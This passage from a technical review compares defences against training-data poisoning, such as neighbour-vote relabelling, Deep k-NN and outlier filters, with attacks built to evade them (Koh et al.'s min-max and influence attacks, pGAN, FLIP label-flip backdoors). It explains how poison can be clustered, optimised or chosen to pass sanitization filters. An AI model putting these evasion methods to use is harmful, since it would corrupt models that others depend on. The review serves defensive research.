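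They compared the methods on three tasks. Moon is an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents, with 500 training examples. The second is again MNIST 1 versus 7. IMDB consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 20,000 training examples that a language model had converted into lists of 768 numbers. Alfa and alfa-tilt are label-flipping attacks by Xiao and colleagues. These are the accuracies in percent at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

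| Data and attack | Flipped | Plain SVM | SVM with relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, greedy attack | 10% | 91.8 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| | 25% | 82.2 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Moon, farthest points | 10% | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| | 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Moon, alfa | 10% | 89.3 | 95.4 | 90.2 |
| | 25% | 75.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | 10% | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| | 25% | 72.2 | 79.1 | 82.4 |
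| MNIST, support vectors | 10% | 92.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| | 25% | 74.1 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| MNIST, alfa-tilt | 10% | 97.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| | 25% | 71.3 | 52.6 | 78.8 |
| IMDB, influential reviews | 10% | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| | 25% | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

Relabelling did well against the greedy attack, as it had in 2018, and matched FLORAL when 25% of the labels were flipped. It was also the best of the three methods against the milder alfa attack. But against alfa-tilt on MNIST with 25% flipped, it left the classifier barely more accurate than chance. On IMDB, the gap between the plain SVM and relabelling widened as more labels were flipped. With 40% flipped, the SVM reached 85.8% accuracy without relabelling and 70.6% with it.

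The attack on the farthest points shows how this can happen. It flips the labels that should be easiest to correct under the first assumption, yet relabelling barely helped, probably because the farthest points lie next to each other. If the attacker flips 125 of 500 labels at the outer edges of the two crescents, most of a flipped point's 20 neighbours may be flipped too, so the majority vote keeps the wrong label. On IMDB, something similar may have spread wrong labels to genuine reviews.

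These failures occurred even though Bal and colleagues did not tune any of the attacks to get past relabelling. But the comparison probably understates what relabelling can do. They set the agreement threshold between 0.75 and 0.95 to match the amount of poison, instead of using the original experiment's 0.5, and fixed $k$ at 20 for Moon and 1,000 for IMDB instead of tuning it on trusted data. For FLORAL, by contrast, they tried several strengths of internal attack on Moon and reported the best.

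They also say that relabelling fails on clean data, because it lowered accuracy on the unpoisoned Moon set from 96.8% to 88.1%. That conclusion looks too strong. With two other SVM settings, final accuracy on clean data was the same with or without relabelling, 95.2% for one setting and 96.4% for the other. Relabelling happens before the SVM is trained, so the new labels should have been the same each time. Clean-data accuracy fell less on MNIST, from 99.2% to 97.7%, and negligibly on IMDB.

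### Voting in a neural network's feature space

Euclidean distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same kind of thing. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore measured distance in a neural network's feature space, where each image is represented by the numbers the network computes just before its final decision. They do not cite the 2018 paper, but their method is similar to the one in it and even closer to Wilson's. It removes an example if its label is not the most common among its $k$ neighbours.

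They designed it for clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has the correct label. For instance, an attacker who wants the network to mistake one particular aeroplane for a frog makes small changes to some frog pictures, so that they still look like frogs to a person but sit around the aeroplane in feature space. After training on them, the network classifies that whole area as frog. A vote can expose these pictures because they are labelled "frog" but most of their neighbours are aeroplanes. Relabelling them would be a mistake, since it would label frogs as aeroplanes.

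Peri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, and compared it with filters that look for outliers within each class:

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons caught by the neighbour vote | 799 of 800 | 510 of 510 |
| Poisons caught by distance from the class centre | 395 of 800 | 509 of 510 |
| Poisons caught by a one-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 114 of 510 |
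| Clean images removed by the neighbour vote | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The feature-collision attack moves each poison as close as possible to the target image, and the convex-polytope attack surrounds the target with poisons. The one-class SVM, a version of one of the 2018 outlier filter's detectors with a curved boundary, missed most of the poison even though it used the same feature space. Checking whether a point's label matched those of its neighbours was more reliable than checking whether the point was far from its own class.

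If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can never make up a majority of any neighbourhood. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but a large $k$ is fairly safe, and Peri and colleagues recommend setting it to one to two times the size of the largest class. When $k$ was more than four times that size, the method removed so many clean images that accuracy dropped sharply.

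A large $k$ helps only if there are enough clean examples nearby to win the vote. The defence began to fail when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Peri and colleagues fixed this by duplicating the smaller class's images before the vote. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger clean-label attack, confirmed that the vote catches every poison once $k$ is about twice the number of poisons. But when the poisons outnumbered the clean examples of the target's class, the vote missed most of them and the attack still worked.

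## Do the defences hold against attackers who plan for them?

An attacker who plans for the outlier filter can get poison past it, but in the most direct test the attacker needed a lot of poison to do much damage. The closest evidence on relabelling comes from a similar neighbour check that deletes suspicious examples instead. Attackers could largely evade that check too, but only with a far weaker attack.

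### Attacks built to pass a filter

Paudice and colleagues wrote that their results showed a need for more realistic attacks, planned against the whole system and not just the learning algorithm. Nine months later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented three such attacks.

They tested five filters, each of which discards the most unusual-looking 5% of points in each class. One measures a point's distance from the centre of its class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. A third discards points that a model trained on all the data fits badly, and a fourth discards points that depart from the data's main directions of variation. The last uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, as the 2018 filter does. The attacker adds poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data,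 and knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. An attack succeeds only if it raises the error whichever filter the defender uses.

Attacks designed without the filters in mind did badly. Even after Koh and colleagues moved the older gradient attack's points back into the region that the centre-based filters accept, the attack never raised the error on Enron, a collection of emails, above 10%. Without poison, the error was 3%.

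Their own attacks rely on two ideas. One is to cluster the poisoned points. If an attacker adds six identical points, each has its fifth-nearest neighbour at a distance of zero, however far the group lies from the rest of the data. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

Clustering doesn't get poison points past the centre-based filters, since 3% poison barely moves the centre of a class. The attacker instead uses the second idea, constrained optimisation, against these filters. The attacker climbs the gradient as in the optimal attack, but after each step moves the point to the nearest position within the filter's threshold.

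Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisoned points need not weaken an attack on two-class SVMs or logistic regression. Their theorem assumes that the region the filter accepts is fixed and, for each class, convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the region. Under these assumptions, an attacker who can produce given weights with $n$ poisoned points can also produce them with at most $n$ points in only two distinct positions, one per class.

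The reason is easiest to see for an SVM. Training ends where the slope of the loss is zero, so poison affects the weights only through what it adds to that slope. A poisoned point with features $x$ and label $y$ adds $-yx$ if it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Ten such points labelled $+1$ add minus the sum of their features, and ten copies of their average add the same amount. Because the region the filter accepts is convex, a filter that accepts the ten points also accepts their average. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because the theorem allows fractional numbers of copies and a real filter shifts slightly when the poison changes.

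The gradient version, called the influence attack, was slow, taking 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron. The other two attacks first choose "decoy" weights that do badly on the test data but fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that steers training towards those weights, which avoids the nested optimisation. One of these attacks reached 17% error in 27 seconds. The other, the min-max attack, considers only points that the defence accepts and the decoy weights fit well, and repeatedly adds the one that the current model fits worst.

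These are the lowest errors that the attacks achieved across the filters tested, with 3% poison added:

| Dataset | Attack | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | Min-max | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Min-max | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | Influence | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | Influence | 0.7% | Little change |
| MNIST, all ten digits | Min-max | 7.5% | 13.7% |

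The result for 1 versus 7 was expected, because the same three researchers had proved in 2017 that the two centre-based filters together limit the damage on that task when there is little poison. They suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate. The 2018 filter's spam task had only 54 features, compared with 5,116 for Enron.

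Stronger regularisation, which Lupu's group has proposed as a remedy, generally increased the error here when the defender used the filter that measures distance from the class centre. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. However, they kept the poison fixed while varying the regularisation strength, and they didn't tune that strength on trusted data, whereas Lupu's group did.

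### Trusted and contaminated reference data

All five filters learn what normal data look like from the training set, including the poisoned points. The 2018 filter learns this from trusted data, and clustering the poisoned points together isn't enough to evade it. In the earlier one-feature example, six poisoned points at 6.0 would each score 3.4, the same as a single point there, because the filter measures distance only to trusted examples, and it would discard all six.

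Trusted data also prevent the attacker from moving the class centres. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang added 30% poison to the 1-versus-7 task and raised the error by 39 percentage points, partly by shifting the centres until one of the filters stopped working.

Koh and colleagues point out that the 2018 filter uses only trusted examples, but they did not test it. Their evidence therefore does not fully support their conclusion that simple sanitization defences fail. The neighbour filter in their experiments contributed almost nothing, but this is little evidence about a neighbour filter that the attacker can't contaminate.

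Constrained optimisation is still a threat in principle. A filter fitted on trusted data has a fixed boundary, which is easier to plan around if the attacker knows the trusted examples. With the 2018 score that uses the nearest point in one sample of 20, the filter accepts anything within a distance $t$ of a sampled example, so the accepted region is a union of 20 balls. For a linear classifier, the worst-fitted point in each ball lies on its surface, in a direction determined by the classifier's weights, so the attacker would need to compare only 20 candidates. The theorem doesn't cover this region, because a union of balls is not generally convex, but the min-max attack doesn't require convexity.

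The damage would depend on the size of $t$. When data have many features, even genuine neighbours tend to be far apart, so $t$ has to be large. Genuine examples spread that distance over many features, but an attacker can use all of it in the one direction that most affects the classifier. Koh and colleagues did not run this attack, so its actual harm is unknown.

### Clustering can give the poison away

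A defender can also look for points that are suspiciously close together. Beta Poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues proposed in 2021, produces such points. The attacker blends several genuine examples of one class, chooses the proportions that place the blend where that class is densest, and gives it the other class's label. This avoids solving the bilevel problem, but the blends end up near the class average and so near each other.

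Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, reversed the outlier filter by flagging points that are unusually close to others. One of their detectors uses a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours, which by default are a tenth of the dataset. With 20% poison, it caught every poisoned point and flagged no genuine ones, both on MNIST 4 versus 6 and on aeroplanes versus ships from CIFAR-10. Another of their detectors, which flags points close to the average of the opposite class, did equally well.

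These perfect scores are best cases. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the distance thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which a defender can't do without knowing which points are poisoned. The first detector also benefits from the large amount of poison. When 20% of the dataset is poisoned, the tenth of the dataset nearest to a poisoned point can consist entirely of other poisoned points. At the 3% that Koh and colleagues used, less than a third of those neighbours could be poisoned, so the average distance would look more normal. A defender could count fewer neighbours, but an attacker could respond by spreading the poisoned points out. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their detectors to future work.

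### pGAN against the 2018 filter

Two of the filter's designers, Muñoz-González and Lupu, later took part in the most direct test of it. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a neural network to produce poison that resembles genuine data. Their method, pGAN, trains three models together:

- The generator turns random numbers into poisoned examples, all with a label that the attacker has chosen.
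- The discriminator estimates how likely an example with that label is to be genuine.
- The classifier stands in for the defender's model and learns from a mixture of genuine and generated examples.

The generator and discriminator alone would form an ordinary generative adversarial network, in which the generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. Adding the classifier gives the generator a second aim:

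$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \gamma\, V(D, G) + (1-\gamma)\, W(C, G)$$

Here $V$ is high when the discriminator $D$ separates genuine from generated examples well, and $W$ is high when the classifier $C$ fits its training mixture well. The generator $G$ is trained to lower both, and the pGAN weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The generator only imitates genuine data when $\gamma$ is 1, and nothing keeps the poison close to the real examples when $\gamma$ is 0.

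The only part of $W$ that the generator can change by moving its points is the classifier's loss on those points, so it produces examples that the discriminator accepts as members of one class but the classifier assigns to another. Because the generator doesn't maximise test error directly, pGAN needs much less computation than solving the bilevel problem and is practical against neural networks.

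In the main test, a neural network classified handwritten 3s and 5s, and the poisoned images were labelled 5. The defender used the 2018 score based on the fifth-nearest neighbour in a random sample of 20, with 500 trusted images per class and a retention percentile of 95%. Poisoned images replaced genuine 5s, so the training set stayed the same size. At a pGAN weight of 0.1, the error rose from 2.5% without poison to over 12% at 40% poisoning, and higher weights raised it less.

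At pGAN weights of 0.1 and above, the filter discarded about 5% of the genuine images, as intended, and a smaller share of the poisoned ones. It still discarded a smaller share of the poisoned images when Muñoz-González and colleagues set the retention percentile to 90%. They explain that the generator avoids the sparse regions where unusual genuine images lie, so its output is more typical than the real data. A stricter threshold is therefore unlikely to help, because it would mostly remove genuine images.

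The large amount of poison limits how far this result applies in practice. With 500 training images per class, 40% poisoning meant replacing 400 of the 500 genuine 5s, and losing them may account for some of the extra error. The trusted set was also as large as the training set, as in the 2018 experiments, so training on it alone should have given an error close to 2.5%.

At 20% poisoning, the gap between the clean and poisoned classifiers also narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. The attack did less damage on pictures of sneakers and ankle boots than on digits. In a two-feature example with a linear classifier, the kind of model the 2018 filter was designed to protect, poisoned points close to the genuine data had very little effect even without a filter.

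However, pGAN's discriminator represents whatever detector the defender might use, rather than this filter specifically, so an attacker who optimised against the filter's actual rule might do better.

An attacker who wants one particular kind of mistake can also succeed with less poison. In a test with all ten digits and 10,000 training images, 4% poison raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%. The overall error rose only slightly, so a defender who monitored overall accuracy could miss the attack. The 400 poisoned images were still a large share of those labelled 5, since only about a tenth of the digits are 5s.

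### Neighbour checks against planned label flips

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied a check closely related to the 2018 relabelling rule. The check scores each training example by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The defender then deletes examples with high scores instead of relabelling them.

The attack was FLIP, which Jha, Hayase and Oh introduced in 2023. FLIP plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker first trains networks on images that contain a trigger pattern and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels on the unaltered images that would make a new network's weights change in a similar way, and uses those labels to decide which ones to flip. Flipping 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, or 3%, made the network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Its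 accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

Dey and Islam measured detection by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For an attack that makes the network mistake dogs for cats, the same neighbour check gave very different results depending on the features used to find neighbours:

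| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The first network, trained on clean labels instead | 0.995 |

The first network had learned to fit the wrong labels, so it placed many of the mislabelled dogs among the cats, where their neighbours were also labelled as cats. The third row is a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need the check. It shows that the poisoned labels caused the problem, not the network's design.

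This matters more for later versions of the neighbour vote, such as Deep k-NN, than for the 2018 rule. The 2018 rule measured distances between the original input features, which flipped labels can't change. For photographs, the vote needs features from a neural network, so the defender would need a network trained on other data. DINOv2 is one such network, and it suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its features gets 96.3% of the images right, but Dey and Islam warn that it may do much worse on medical scans or satellite images.

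The backdoor could also survive filtering with a high AUROC. Using DINOv2 features, the defender deleted 2,728 examples from the dog-to-cat data and caught 68% of the flips. The 480 or so flips that remained made up about 1% of the training set, yet the retrained network classified 53.6% of the triggered dogs as cats, down from 94.7% with no defence.

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's image model and scoring code. This attacker chose the most useful flips that would score below a set limit, accounting for how nearby flips make each other look normal. Under the same limit, the attacker could place only five flips against the neighbour check, compared with 579 against a check that compares each image with its class average. The class-average check had done better against the original attack, but it caught only 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it, while the neighbour check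 caught 58.5% of those same flips.

When the attacker tried to evade the neighbour check and the defender used it to delete 5% of the data, the network classified 13.8% of triggered dogs as cats, compared with 6.1% for a network trained on clean labels. The original attack had achieved 94.7%. Deleting the data accounted for only four or five percentage points of the drop. Most of it came from the attacker giving up the most damaging flips to avoid detection. A stronger attacker might do better, since this one chose which examples to flip but did not recompute the labels to suit the new constraint.

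The attacker has more images to exploit when the classes overlap more. Among the training images of dogs, 265 had neighbours that were at least half cats, so the attacker could label them as cats without standing out, but no truck had neighbours that were at least half deer. When the attacker could use only images that met this threshold, the truck-to-deer attack succeeded just 0.2% of the time.

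The 2018 rule would probably miss the same well-hidden flips, because it relies on the same neighbours. When it did catch a flip, relabelling could restore the correct label and keep the image, which deletion would lose. Dey and Islam did not try this, but they suggest it as a next step. Their attack also uses a pattern to trigger a single mistake, whereas the 2018 rule was designed for attackers who want to raise the overall error.
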